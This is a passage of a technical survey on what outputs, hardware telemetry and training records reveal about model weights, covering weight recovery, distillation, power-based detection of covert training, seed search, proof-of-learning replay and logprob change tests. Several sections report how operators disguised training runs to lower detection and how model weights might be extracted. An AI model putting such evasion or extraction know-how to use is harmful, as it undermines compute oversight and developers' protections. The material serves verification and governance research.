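An outsider who recovers W also recovers the final hidden vectors, up to the same unknown rotation or matrix. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to then solve for the lower layers one by one, and attributed the difficulty to the network's nonlinearity. Khilar proposes instead that the outputs do not contain the information needed to determine the lower weights.

The evidence comes from another artificial network, in which a fixed matrix maps eight input numbers to a vector x with 64 entries. A matrix W₁ multiplies x to produce the inputs of 32 tanh neurons. A second matrix maps the neurons' outputs back to 64 numbers, which the network adds to x before rescaling the sum.

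W₁ has 32 × 64 = 2,048 weights. But x comes from only eight numbers, so it always lies in the same eight-dimensional subspace and has no component in the other 56 dimensions. W₁ can therefore change in 32 × 56 = 1,792 of its 2,048 dimensions, or 87.5%, without affecting the output. When Khilar changed W₁ substantially in those directions, the logits differed only by rounding error, about 10⁻¹⁴. Similarly, if one of the flower classifier's measurements were always zero, the three weights for that measurement could take any value.

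Khilar also added two neurons whose effects cancelled, which left the outputs unchanged. The outputs therefore do not even determine how many neurons the layer has.

Khilar concludes that the failure to go deeper "is not a missing trick but a property of the observation map", the relation between weights and outputs. The toy network is proof that outputs can leave most of a matrix undetermined, but extending the conclusion to real transformers is much harder to justify.

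The 87.5% figure follows from letting x fill only eight of its 64 dimensions. If x filled 60, 128 of the 2,048 dimensions would be free, and if it filled all 64, this kind of freedom would disappear. Real models may be closer to this last case. The first layer of Llama 3.1 8B receives vectors from a table of 128,256 tokens, which are unlikely to all lie in a small subspace of the 4,096-dimensional space. In the larger open models that Carlini and colleagues tested, the final hidden vectors filled essentially every dimension. This only suggests that the inputs to a layer do the same, because a layer's outputs can fill more dimensions than its inputs, as in Khilar's network, where the outputs fill 40.

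Khilar cites earlier findings that the internal values of trained networks have a low intrinsic dimension, meaning that they lie on a surface with few independent directions. However, a curved surface can have few such directions and still extend into every dimension of the space. Khilar's example is a circle, which is one-dimensional but doesn't fit on a line. If a neuron's inputs lie on a circle around the origin, an observer can recover both of its weights. Weights can be completely invisible only if the inputs lie in a flat subspace. If the inputs vary only slightly in some directions, rounding could still hide the corresponding weights in practice by erasing their effect.

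Weights that never affect the outputs also don't prevent someone from making a working copy, since any values will do. Khilar states that the outputs determine the rest of the toy layer up to symmetries, provided it has no redundant neurons. An outsider who could not calculate the remaining weights would therefore have enough information but lack a technique. The example rules out recovering the exact file but not an equivalent network.

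Counting bits also does not rule out recovering the other 7.5 billion weights of Llama 3.1 8B from full logits. Those weights contain at most 1.2×10¹¹ bits, and about 920,000 replies would contain as many if each supplied 4,096 independent 32-bit numbers. If each reply were a single token, at least about 7 billion replies would be needed.

Khilar acknowledges that no theorem rules out recovery for realistic architectures. The theorem by Sarangi and colleagues, that finitely many exact outputs determine an analytic network's function, suggests that recovery may be possible. But it requires inputs that can vary continuously, and a language model's user can submit only tokens. It is therefore unknown whether exact logits for all possible prompts would determine a real transformer up to symmetry. Even if they would, nobody has published a method for calculating the lower layers from them.

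### Copying behaviour without the weights

Distillation avoids this problem by training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, without trying to recover the teacher's weights. If the teacher's probabilities are available, training adjusts the student's weights so that its probabilities match the teacher's. Otherwise, the student can learn from the teacher's text. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) describes the usual purpose of distillation as transferring knowledge from a large, complex model to a much smaller one.

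In July 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Realtime-2.1 mini for voice applications, describing it as a "faster, lower-cost distilled reasoning model". The announcement did not name the teacher or explain the training. Distillation differs from weight recovery. A developer with its own teacher already has the teacher's weights, and distils it to get a model that is cheaper to run. A student with fewer weights cannot contain a full copy of the teacher's, and it may have a different number of layers or a different hidden width.

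Distillation can also work with far fewer bits than the teacher's weights contain. Suppose a developer collects a million answers of 1,000 tokens each from Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* model card permits. At 17 bits per token, the answers contain at most 1.7×10¹⁰ bits, or 13% of the capacity of the teacher's weights. The true figure is much lower because text is predictable. This limits how much of the teacher's weights the answers can reveal, but a student trained on them could still become good at similar tasks, especially if it had already learned language from other data.

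Distillation may therefore be the more serious risk for a company worried about competitors. Carlini and colleagues left open whether recovering weights from queries adds to that risk, and they saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the last layer.

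## What power and hardware telemetry reveals

Someone who cannot query a model may still be able to monitor the machines that run it. Suppose an inspector sees only the power draw, temperature, utilization and memory use of each accelerator, a processor such as a GPU that does many calculations in parallel. The inspector can learn very little about individual weights from these readings, but can tell quite reliably whether the machine is training a model.

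### Why the readings vary

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, split a processor's power draw P into two parts:

P = rF + P₀

Power draw can be modeled as P = rF + P₀, where F is the number of arithmetic operations per second, r is the energy each one uses, and P₀ is overhead such as cooling and leakage current. r varies because transistors use energy mainly when they switch. On an NVIDIA A100, changing the number format changed r by a factor of 13.5, changing the values being multiplied changed it by a factor of 1.88, and changing where the data was held changed it by a factor of only 1.04.

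Weights affect power because they are among the values being multiplied. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) found power differences of up to 67% between matrix multiplications of the same size. Energy depended more on how much the values changed from one row or column to the next than on the values themselves. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) cites a later study that found differences of nearly 40%.

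These figures come from artificial extremes, such as matrices filled with a single value. Trained weights look much like random samples from a bell curve, so two trained models of the same design probably use nearly the same power. Renumbering the hidden neurons changes which rows are next to each other, so power could in principle reveal the neurons' order, which no query can. But the effect is likely to be tiny, because random-looking rows look just as random after shuffling.

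A power reading also combines many operations into one number. On an A100, a one-second average can cover up to 312 trillion 16-bit operations. The reading doesn't determine how many operations took place, because the energy used per 16-bit operation ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) in the A100 tests. A draw of 220 watts above the overhead could therefore mean anything from 100 to 200 trillion operations a second.

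The other three readings depend even less on weight values. Temperature follows power with a delay and also depends on the cooling. Utilization is the share of time the processor is busy. Memory use depends on the number of weights and how they are stored, so it can be used to roughly estimate d, but a billion 16-bit weights take up 2 gigabytes whatever their values.

The type of work has a much larger effect. During inference, a language model reads the prompt, which requires a lot of arithmetic, and then generates tokens, which depends more on memory speed. Training repeatedly runs examples forward through the network, works backward to calculate the gradients, and updates the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. The update involves little arithmetic and a lot of memory traffic, so power briefly dips. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload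 Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that this dip was the clearest sign of training.

### How many bits one accelerator reports

The nine counters that Rahman and Tajdari read once a second include the four above. If each reading takes 32 bits, one accelerator produces

9 × 32 × 86,400 = 24,883,200

bits a day, or about 3 megabytes. At that rate, matching the capacity of a billion 16-bit weights would take 643 days, and matching a trillion would take about 1,760 years. The readings contain even less information than this, because a percentage has only 101 possible whole-number values and memory use often stays the same from one second to the next.

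However, large models train on many accelerators. Ten thousand of them would produce as many bits of telemetry in 64 days as a trillion weights contain. The limited volume of telemetry alone therefore does not protect the weights of a model trained on a large monitored cluster. The weights are better protected because the readings barely depend on their values. Accelerators working in step also produce similar readings, so the information grows more slowly than the number of accelerators.

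### Recognizing training from nine counters

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, ranging from a laptop chip to the B200 used in data centres. Of these, 867 were training runs and 352 were inference runs. The other 185 included idle machines, scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining and video processing. At 32 bits per reading, the dataset contains about 128 million bits, which is less than 1% of the capacity of a billion weights.

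They divided each run into short windows, usually of 30 seconds, and calculated 166 summary figures for each, including the average power, how much it fluctuated, and whether a pattern repeated after a certain number of seconds. A random forest of 400 decision trees then classified each window. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the figures and votes on the answer.

Changes in the readings over time matter because average levels can be misleading. In a separate test on one GPU model, 101 of 286 non-training workloads had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic in the range typical of training. The version of the classifier designed for deployment first decides whether the work is machine learning. It then separates training from inference by how the readings change, ignoring the absolute levels of power and memory use.

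The classifier was right 98.2% of the time on runs outside its training data, and at least 99.4% of the time on GPU models missing from that data. Detection was lowest, between 43% and 87%, when people who knew how the classifier worked disguised their training runs using methods that were also missing from the data.

Rahman and Tajdari emphasize that none of this requires access to the weights. The classifier recognized training in networks of many designs and sizes, so it must have relied on features these networks share rather than on particular weights.

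It also misclassified other work as training 3.06% of the time. If that rate applied to every 30-second window, a server that ran only inference would trigger about 88 false alarms a day. A regulator would need a way to combine evidence from many windows.

### One meter for a whole data centre

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, developed a method for distinguishing AI training from inference using only a facility's total power. When thousands of accelerators train one model, they typically compute in sync and then exchange gradients in sync. This cycle repeats about once a second, and the facility's power rises and falls with it. Inference has no such common rhythm because requests start and finish at different times.

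The training rhythm drifts, since one slow machine delays all the others. The test therefore follows it over time:

- It divides a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
- In each frame, it measures how strongly the power oscillates at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second, compared with the median frequency in that frame.
- It finds the path through the frames, with one frequency per frame, that has the highest score.

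The score of a path is

V = (L₁ + L₂ + … + L₃₆ − S) / 36

where each L is the natural logarithm of the relative strength at the chosen frequency, and S is the number of steps the path takes between neighbouring frequencies. A steady rhythm five times as strong as the median scores ln 5, or about 1.6. Inference also gets a positive score, because the best path picks out chance fluctuations. With the threshold set at about 0.91, only 1% of inference recordings raise a false alarm.

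At that threshold, the test detected at least 96% of five-minute recordings of ordinary training. A simpler test that looked for a fixed frequency detected 98% when the rhythm was steady but only 23% when it drifted by 0.4 cycles per second. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second, because a one-second average can cover a full cycle and cancel out the rise and fall. Five minutes at two readings a second is 600 readings, or 19,200 bits for the entire data centre.

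A 1% false-alarm rate would still mean about three false alarms a day. To watch for longer, Kimpson and colleagues calculate p for each recording, which is roughly the share of inference recordings that score at least as high. They convert it to

e = 1 / (2√p)

and multiply the values of e from successive recordings. The alarm sounds when the product exceeds 1,000. If the facility is running only inference, e averages 1, and a theorem called Ville's inequality limits the chance that the product ever exceeds 1,000 to one in 1,000. This holds however long the inspector watches, provided that the recordings are independent.

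Each recording was compared with 5,000 simulated inference recordings, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/5,001, which gives an e-value of about 35. Two such recordings in a row bring the product of the e-values to about 1,250 and raise the alarm within ten minutes. An unremarkable recording with a p-value of 0.5 gives an e-value of about 0.71, which lowers the product.

The table shows the two hardest cases, in which the operator deliberately obscured the rhythm. Each row gives the share of 200 simulated runs detected by that time.

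| Time watched | Hard case | Hardest case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 68% | 44% |
| 6 hours | 100% | 75% |
| 24 hours | 100% | 87% |

For 25 runs in the hardest case, the evidence did not grow on average, so watching for longer would not have helped. But in a small experiment, hiding the training this well took 93% more computation to reach the same loss. The test raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without the main training run.

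All of these recordings were simulated. The training part of the simulation draws on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the inference part themselves and had not checked it against real power data. Their detection rates are therefore weaker evidence than Rahman and Tajdari's, which come from real machines. Real inference may also be more regular than the simulation assumes, which would cause more false alarms.

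Other regular workloads can look like training. The study simulated five of them, and each of three classifiers labelled at least 97% of the recordings as training. One of the five workloads carried out every step of training but discarded the update, so the weights never changed.

### What faster measurements add

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, confirmed this last result on a real GPU. A probe clamped around the power cable measured the current 199,808 times a second, at 16 bits per reading. Kimpson fitted a detector only to recordings of permitted work (reading prompts, generating tokens and idling), so that it would flag anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows of training and 0.6% of windows of token generation. It flagged training runs that discarded every update just as often as ordinary training.

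The detector also flagged almost all work unrelated to AI, so an alarm does not prove that the GPU was training, let alone that any weights changed. Because the results come from one GPU and a model with 168 million weights, they don't show how well the method would work on a large cluster.

The probe produces about 2.8×10¹¹ bits a day, 11,000 times as many as the nine counters. That would match the capacity of a billion weights in 83 minutes and a trillion in 58 days. But most of the extra bits don't seem to help much in recognizing training. Gargiulo and Kulp sampled the electrical current ten million times a second and separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy. Keeping one sample in 256 made little difference to the accuracy.

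Fine-grained physical measurements can sometimes reveal much more, and Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work that used them to recover network architectures and weights. At these sampling rates, a small network's weights may contain fewer bits than a few minutes of measurements, so the counting argument no longer rules out recovering them.

### Predicting the outcome of training

Training software can report quantities that hardware counters cannot, including some calculated directly from the weights. In *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry*, Naik, Nguyen and Singh (2026) tested how much these quantities reveal about the finished model. They trained small image classifiers in 23,788 runs of up to 15 epochs (passes through the training data), using three architectures and two datasets.

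After every epoch, they recorded the loss, the accuracy on the training data and two internal measurements. One was the growth of the weight norm:

(‖θₑ‖ − ‖θ₀‖) / ‖θ₀‖

Here θ₀ is the list of starting weights, θₑ is the list after epoch e, and ‖θ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The other measured how consistent the gradients were. For each of up to 200,000 weights, it divided the size of the average gradient by how much the gradient varied between batches, then averaged these ratios. A weight whose gradient stays near 3 gets a high value, and one whose gradient alternates between 3 and −3 gets zero.

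They also counted the inactive neurons in a late layer once, early in training. A model built from decision trees then used these measurements and four training settings, such as the learning rate, to predict how the run would end.

After five epochs, the predictions explained 92% to 99% of the variation in final accuracy, depending on the architecture and dataset. For the largest architecture, ResNet-18, on the CIFAR-10 photographs, the average error was 3.2 percentage points, compared with 26.9 for always guessing the mean. After only one epoch, the predictions explained 84% to 97% of the variation.

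The model also predicted which runs would fail, meaning that their loss became numerically invalid or their final accuracy was too low to be useful. After five epochs, it assigned a higher risk to a run that failed than to one that succeeded at least 99.1% of the time.

Naik and colleagues compared predictions from loss and accuracy alone with predictions that also used the gradients and weight norm, leaving the training settings out of both. With these internal measurements, the predictions explained 0.5 to 6 percentage points more of the variation. The gain was consistent but often small, and for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the training settings reduced the error more than the internal measurements did.

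The predictions may be less accurate for other kinds of runs. The test runs often had settings close to those used to build the model, which probably made them easier to predict. A model built from ResNet-18 runs on CIFAR-10 was off by an average of 31 points on images of clothing, although it still ranked runs fairly well. The study did not include language models or long training runs.

Five epochs of telemetry from one run consist of 21 numbers, or 672 bits at 32 bits each. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, which could hold more than 300 million bits. The weight norm is computed directly from those weights but barely narrows them down. For a network with two weights, (3, 4), (5, 0) and (−4, 3) all have a norm of 5. With 11 million weights, knowing the norm exactly removes only one of 11 million dimensions. Many different weight settings have the same accuracy, so predicting the accuracy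 does not require knowing which one training will reach.

### Why training is visible when the weights are not

If two companies train the same architecture on the same hardware from different random starting weights, their power readings will be nearly the same even though their final weights will be very different. Because the readings depend so little on the weights, a detector can recognize both runs, but the readings reveal little about which set of weights either company has.

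A 30-second window of Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry is 8,640 bits long. If training and other work are equally likely, it takes 1 bit of information to specify whether the machine is training, and a classifier that is right 98.2% of the time supplies at least 0.87 of that bit. If the readings had exactly the same distribution for every possible set of weights, a recording of any length would supply none of the billions of bits needed to identify the weights.

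The values being multiplied affect power draw, so power telemetry probably carries some information about the weights. But watching for longer helps much more with detecting training than with recovering weights. Each cycle adds evidence about whether training is happening, so even a weak signal can become convincing after a few hundred cycles. To recover the weights, each new cycle would have to reveal something the earlier ones had not, and most cycles look almost the same.

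## Whether a training history can be reconstructed

Telemetry can reveal that a model is training, but an auditor may also want to know how its weights changed at each step. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox et al., 2026) describes a language model with 1.61 billion weights that the company Gensyn trained in 80,957 steps. Recording every weight at 16 bits after each step would take 2.1×10¹⁵ bits, which the auditor's telemetry would need about 200,000 years to supply.

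This count is far too high because it counts 1.61 billion new unknowns at every step, although training calculates each new set of weights from the previous one.

### Counting randomness instead of steps

The chain rule splits the entropy of a trajectory with n steps into the amounts that its successive settings add:

H(θ₀, θ₁, …, θₙ) = H(θ₀) + H(θ₁ | θ₀) + … + H(θₙ | θ₀, …, θₙ₋₁)

Each term after H(θ₀) is the uncertainty that one step adds for someone who knows everything before it. Suppose the auditor knows the code, the data and its order, and the arithmetic is deterministic, so the same calculation always gives the same result. The auditor could then calculate θ₁ from θ₀, θ₂ from θ₁, and so on. Every term after H(θ₀) would be zero, so the trajectory would have no more entropy than the starting weights.

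The flower classifier's trajectory contains 24,024 numbers, which take up 384,384 bits at 16 bits each. For this auditor, the trajectory's entropy is at most 384 bits, the size of the starting weights. If the software generates those weights from an unknown 32-bit seed, the entropy is at most 32 bits. That limit would be the same for a model with a trillion weights and a million training steps, even if the seed also set the order of the data.

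### Searching for a 32-bit seed

A 32-bit seed has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values. Two one-token answers can hold up to 34 bits, so the counting argument no longer rules out identifying the seed, and with it the final weights and all earlier ones. In practice, two tokens would rarely be enough, because models trained on the same data with different seeds often give the same answer.

Precise logprobs would tell the auditor more. Suppose 20 bits of each logprob vary unpredictably from seed to seed. Three logprobs then supply 60 bits, and the expected number of wrong seeds that match all three is

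2³² / 2⁶⁰ = 2⁻²⁸

or about one in 270 million. The auditor would also have to reproduce the arithmetic of the server that returned the logprobs.

To use those logprobs, however, the auditor has to know what the model would have answered under each candidate seed. The obvious method is to train a model from every seed, which takes about 4.3 billion training runs. Training Open-1B took 27.8 days on 48 NVIDIA H100 processors. At that rate, trying every seed on a million H100s would take nearly 16,000 years. If a training run for the flower classifier takes a millisecond, one processor could try every seed in 50 days.

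Both searches are for the same 32 bits, so they differ only in the computation required. Faster hardware or a better method might make recovery possible when an auditor has enough bits but the search takes too long, whereas no amount of computing power can help an auditor who has too few bits. The auditor might also guess well. Open-1B's published seed is 42, a popular choice among programmers, so an auditor who tried popular numbers first would have found it almost immediately.

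A better method might avoid training each candidate. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) found that a language model's random starting weights make it favour certain outputs, and that traces of these preferences remain detectable throughout training. An auditor could generate the starting weights for a seed and compare their preferences with those of the finished model. If each comparison took one second on one processor, checking every seed would take 136 processor-years instead of 16 billion. A test that wrongly accepted one seed in a million would still leave about 4,300 candidates to train in full. The published test also uses the model's final hidden vectors, which most outsiders can't see.

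*Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) found statistical patterns in generated text that reflect a model's training history, including its random seed. This is evidence that outputs contain information about the seed, but recognizing text from existing models is much easier than finding one unknown seed among billions.

The seed cannot always be recovered from a model's outputs. Suppose the seed sets only the flower classifier's starting weights. In each step of plain gradient descent, the changes to the three rows of weights add up to zero because the errors in the three probabilities add up to zero. The eight column totals therefore keep their starting values, apart from rounding. If the species overlap and training runs long enough with suitable step sizes, the differences between rows settle at the same values whatever the starting weights were. The logprobs depend only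 on those differences, so by then they reveal nothing about the seed. But anyone with the weights file could still test each seed by comparing the file's column totals with those of the starting weights that seed produces, without training a model.

### Secret data, noisy hardware and private traffic

Gensyn published Open-1B's training data. If the data were secret, each training step could add as much entropy as its batch of text contains. The full run used 400 billion tokens, which hold at most 6.8×10¹² bits at 17 bits each. Open-1B's final loss on unseen text was 2.58 nats, or 3.7 bits, per token. An auditor with a model this good could compress similar text to about that rate, so for them the data would contain about 1.5×10¹² bits.

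That is 0.07% of the first count, but still about 150 years of telemetry. The counting argument can therefore hold again if the data is secret, even when a secret seed is not enough.

Hardware can also add randomness. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A graphics processor splits long sums among thousands of parallel units and may combine the parts in a different order each time.

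In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues model the randomness that remains when the seed, data and code are known as independent noise z at every step. Each step adds H(z) bits, so the entropy of the trajectory grows in proportion to the number of steps. They also trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, for 78,000 steps and repeated the run with the same starting weights and data order. The repeated run's final weights were 0.955 times as far from the original's as those of an independently trained model. When they instead repeated one step at a time, starting each from the original run's saved weights, the distance was only 0.001 on the same scale.

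Jia and colleagues assumed fresh noise and so concluded that a verifier could not reproduce a whole run exactly, but engineers can remove much of that noise. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) turned off the feature that lets software choose among calculation methods as it runs. Repeating a step on the same type of processor then gave exactly the same weights, though the weights still differed by about 10⁻⁶ between an RTX 4090 and a Tesla V100.

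This remaining difference is not necessarily random. If both processors are deterministic and the auditor doesn't know which one the trainer used, the uncertainty is just 1 bit for the entire run. The auditor may be unable to calculate the trajectory efficiently without the right processor, but that obstacle is computational and adds no uncertainty.

*Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026) reports that repeated runs with the same seed differed in loss by up to about 0.02 nats, and that this noise could determine whether some unstable runs stalled.

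A model that keeps learning from private conversations keeps adding uncertainty about its training history. The auditor's telemetry supplies about 28 million bits a day, which equals the information in 7.5 million tokens at 3.7 bits per token. If the model learns from more text than that each day, uncertainty about its trajectory can grow faster than the auditor's record. It may grow more slowly, because an update may preserve little of the text. The size of the weight file limits the entropy of the current weights but not that of the trajectory.

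Reinforcement learning need not add much entropy, even though the model generates its own training text. If a known seed controls the sampling and a program assigns the rewards, an auditor could in principle regenerate everything, provided the software that generates the text is also deterministic. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab obtained identical outputs in 1,000 repeated runs in 2025, with a slowdown of about 61.5%. The team behind SGLang, a program for running language models, reduced the slowdown to about 34% and helped extend the method to fully reproducible reinforcement learning.

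The program that generates text and the one that trains on it can also calculate different probabilities for the same tokens. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) made the probabilities match bit for bit, even when the two programs divide the model among different numbers of processors. The seed still does not determine the messages that real users send.

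### Replaying a claimed history

Checking a history is much easier than discovering one, because the trainer can supply the missing information. The usual record is a training transcript, which contains the data, settings, seed and checkpoints (saved copies of the weights). Even with a transcript, repeating the whole run takes as much compute as the original training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) calls this unworkable for a verifier, partly because of the compute required and partly because trainers are unlikely to reveal their data and weights.

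Jia and colleagues proposed checking selected segments. The verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the claimed steps, and measures the distance to the next checkpoint. Their method checks the segments with the largest weight changes in each epoch. If an epoch has S steps, the trainer saves a checkpoint every k steps, and the verifier checks Q segments per epoch, then the share of steps repeated is

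Qk / S

Training ResNet-20 took 390 steps per epoch. If the trainer saved a checkpoint every 39 steps (k = 39) and the verifier checked one segment per epoch (Q = 1), the verifier would repeat a tenth of the run, and the trainer would save 2,000 checkpoints over 200 epochs. The verifier would still need access to nearly all the training data, because almost every image would appear in at least one checked segment.

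Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, use a sign of a genuine segment that takes less computation to check. A language model usually predicts text better just after training on it. The verifier can test nearby checkpoints on a sample of each segment's data and see whether predictions improve at the right time. Testing 1% of the data adds about 1.3% to the computation used in training. The verifier then repeats the training only for suspicious segments.

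Their protocol also calculates the seed from the training data and a 32-bit number the trainer chooses. The seed sets the starting weights and data order, so changing one training example changes both. This prevents the trainer from choosing a convenient start or order after the fact. The tests can miss small amounts of undisclosed data, and Choi and colleagues say the protocol does not cover online or reinforcement learning, where the data are unknown in advance.

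Both methods need a tolerance for hardware noise. Choi and colleagues divide the gap between the repeated and claimed checkpoints by the distance the weights moved during the segment. The right tolerance depends on the hardware. Suliman and colleagues point out that a verifier who sees errors of 10⁻⁸ on one type of processor might reject an honest trainer who used another, since the error between types can reach 10⁻⁶. Training in BF16 increased the error to as much as 6×10⁻⁴.

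*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) removes the need for a tolerance. The trainer calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds the output of each layer to 32 bits. Two processors usually round to the same value, but they can round differently when a result is almost halfway between two 32-bit numbers. The trainer records which way it rounded in those cases so that the auditor can round the same way. With this method, three types of NVIDIA processor produced identical weights throughout full training runs.

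Once the weights match exactly, the auditor can find the first disputed step by binary search, comparing short cryptographic hashes instead of full checkpoints. For a run of 80,957 steps, this takes at most 17 comparisons.

The log contained about 92 million entries per step for GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights, but the auditor needed only about 21 of them. Specifying which 21, and in which direction to round, takes about 500 bits, compared with 3.7 billion bits for the weights. So in this set-up, the disagreement between processors added very little information per step, although a difference that small can still make two runs end with different weights.

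Srivastava and colleagues report that their log takes less than 1/140 of the space needed to save GPT-2's weights at every step. This advantage probably wouldn't carry over to large training runs, because the log grows with the number of tokens and each step in their test used only 512. At the same size per token, a log for Open-1B's 400 billion tokens would take about 16 petabytes, while saving its weights after every step would take about 0.26 petabytes.

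Donaghy and colleagues do without the log by fixing the order of every calculation, including the sums that combine results from different processors. An auditor can repeat any step on a single NVIDIA processor, an ordinary CPU or an Apple computer and get the same bits. Gensyn had to restart the run several times and checked each restart by comparing hashes of the repeated steps.

| Method | Stored record | Computing cost | Tolerance |
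|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, ResNet-20 | A checkpoint every k steps; one per epoch is already common practice | Qk/S of the training run | Larger than the replay error, smaller than the distance between independent models |
| Choi and colleagues, GPT-2 | 18 checkpoints, about 9 gigabytes at 32 bits per weight | 1.3% of training, plus any repeated segments | Based on the variation between honest repeats |
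| Srivastava and colleagues, GPT-2 | 18 to 22 megabytes of rounding log per step | Training takes 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and a full audit 1.3 to 1.7 times | Zero |
| Donaghy and colleagues, Open-1B | A checkpoint every 100 steps, about 13 terabytes with the optimizer's data | Training takes about 5 times as long | Zero |

A typical Open-1B step took 28 seconds on 48 processors, so repeating it on one H100 would take roughly 20 minutes, and repeating a 100-step segment would take about 37 hours. An auditor with one H100 would need more than three years to repeat the whole run, so Gensyn proposes dividing the work among many volunteers.

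Determinism on one type of hardware adds less overhead. *DASH* (2026) describes it as an increasingly standard practice in industry. The deterministic mode of FlashAttention-3, a widely used program for computing attention in transformers, can reduce throughput by up to 37.9%. DASH reorders the work to make the backward pass of attention up to 1.28 times as fast.

### Whether final weights determine their history

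An auditor who has the final weights but no transcript generally cannot determine a large secret dataset, because the weights hold too few bits. Open-1B's final weights hold at most 2.6×10¹⁰ bits, less than 2% of the estimated 1.5×10¹² bits in its training text. Many different datasets must therefore lead to the same weights, and the auditor cannot tell which one was used without already knowing enough to rule out almost all of them.

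The weights can still preserve part of the history. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (2022), Haim, Yehudai and colleagues recovered a significant fraction of the training images from the weights of some small classifiers.

A training history may be impossible to calculate backwards even when every step is deterministic. Suppose a model has a single weight θ and each step subtracts θ³ from it, which is gradient descent on the loss θ⁴/4 with a step size of 1. Starting weights of −1, 0 and 1 all become 0 after one step, so a final weight of 0 does not determine which of the three came before. Jia and colleagues prove that, in their noise model, the reverse process has at least as much entropy as the forward one, and that the two entropies are equal only if the current weights determine the previous gradient. They suspect that real networks usually have several possible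 pasts but did not prove it.

Different data can also produce nearly the same step. Training usually averages the gradients of all the examples in a batch, and different sets of gradients can have the same average. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) showed that datasets with no examples in common can lead to almost identical weights. They concluded that neither the final weights nor a recorded trajectory can formally prove that training did not use a particular example. A company asked to delete someone's data from a model would therefore have to show how it produced the new weights to prove that it had complied.

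*Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Baluta et al., 2023) reaches a very different result by requiring an exact match. It gives conditions under which no second set of data samples could have produced the same step. An auditor can check these conditions efficiently on real checkpoints, and every checkpoint sampled met them.

The two findings are compatible, because weights can be extremely close without being equal. Suliman and colleagues found that replacing every example in a batch produced an error at least 10,000 times the largest replay error in 32-bit and 16-bit floating point, and about 100 times in BF16. An auditor with a well-chosen tolerance could easily tell such a replacement from ordinary replay error. When only one example in a large batch was replaced, the error was sometimes close to ordinary hardware noise, so the recorded weights were much weaker evidence about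 any single example.

Suliman and colleagues also argue that Baluta's proof covers only the existing ways of choosing substitute data. For simple networks, they found that infinitely many batches of real-valued inputs may give exactly the same gradient. But they conjecture that finding a valid substitute may be computationally infeasible for real images, whose pixel values must be whole numbers within a fixed range. If so, a second training history could exist without anyone being able to find it.

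Counting bits also suggests, but does not prove, that a training step's update nearly identifies its data. A typical Open-1B batch has 4.7 million tokens and at most 8×10⁷ bits, while the weights can hold 2.6×10¹⁰ bits. If updates scattered at random, two different batches would almost never lead to exactly the same weights. But real updates are not random, and the same examples in a different order give the same average gradient apart from rounding.

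Suliman and colleagues considered it unrealistic to always demand an exact match, because the verifier might not have the original hardware. Open-1B has since shown that a trainer can make exact matching possible on other hardware by planning for it before training. For models trained without this planning, a verifier still has to accept small differences, some of which may come from a few substituted training examples.

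## Detecting that a served model has changed

Replaying a training history requires the trainer's data, code and checkpoints. An outsider who can only send queries can still test whether the model behind an interface has changed by comparing its answers from two different times. This does not require estimating any weights, and in favourable cases a few dozen tokens are enough.

### Comparing logprobs from two visits

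The obvious test is to save the logprobs for one prompt and check later whether they are identical. This fails because logprobs fluctuate between identical requests even when nothing has changed. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin and colleagues treat each list of logprobs as a random draw, and test whether two batches of draws come from the same distribution:

1. Send the prompt "x" ten times, each time requesting one token and the logprobs of the likeliest tokens.
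2. Do the same at a later visit.
3. List every token that appears in any of the 20 replies. If a reply omits one of them, fill in the lowest logprob in that reply, since the true value cannot be higher.
4. Average each token's logprob over the ten replies from each visit.
5. Calculate S, the average difference between the two visits, ignoring signs.
6. Pool the 20 replies, shuffle them into two groups of ten, and calculate S again. Repeat this many times.

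For m tokens, the formula is

S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₘ − bₘ|) / m

where aᵢ and bᵢ are token i's average logprobs at the first and second visits. Suppose there are two tokens, with averages of −0.42 and −1.42 at the first visit and −0.45 and −1.36 at the second. The differences are 0.03 and 0.06, so S is 0.045. If only three of 1,000 shuffles give a value at least that large, the p-value is 0.003, which is strong evidence of a change. Shuffling is a fair comparison because, if nothing has changed, it makes no difference which visit a reply came from.

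Even with 20 logprobs in every reply, the 20 replies hold only about 20,000 bits, while the weights of Llama 3.1 8B can hold more than six million times as many.

### How small a change the test detects

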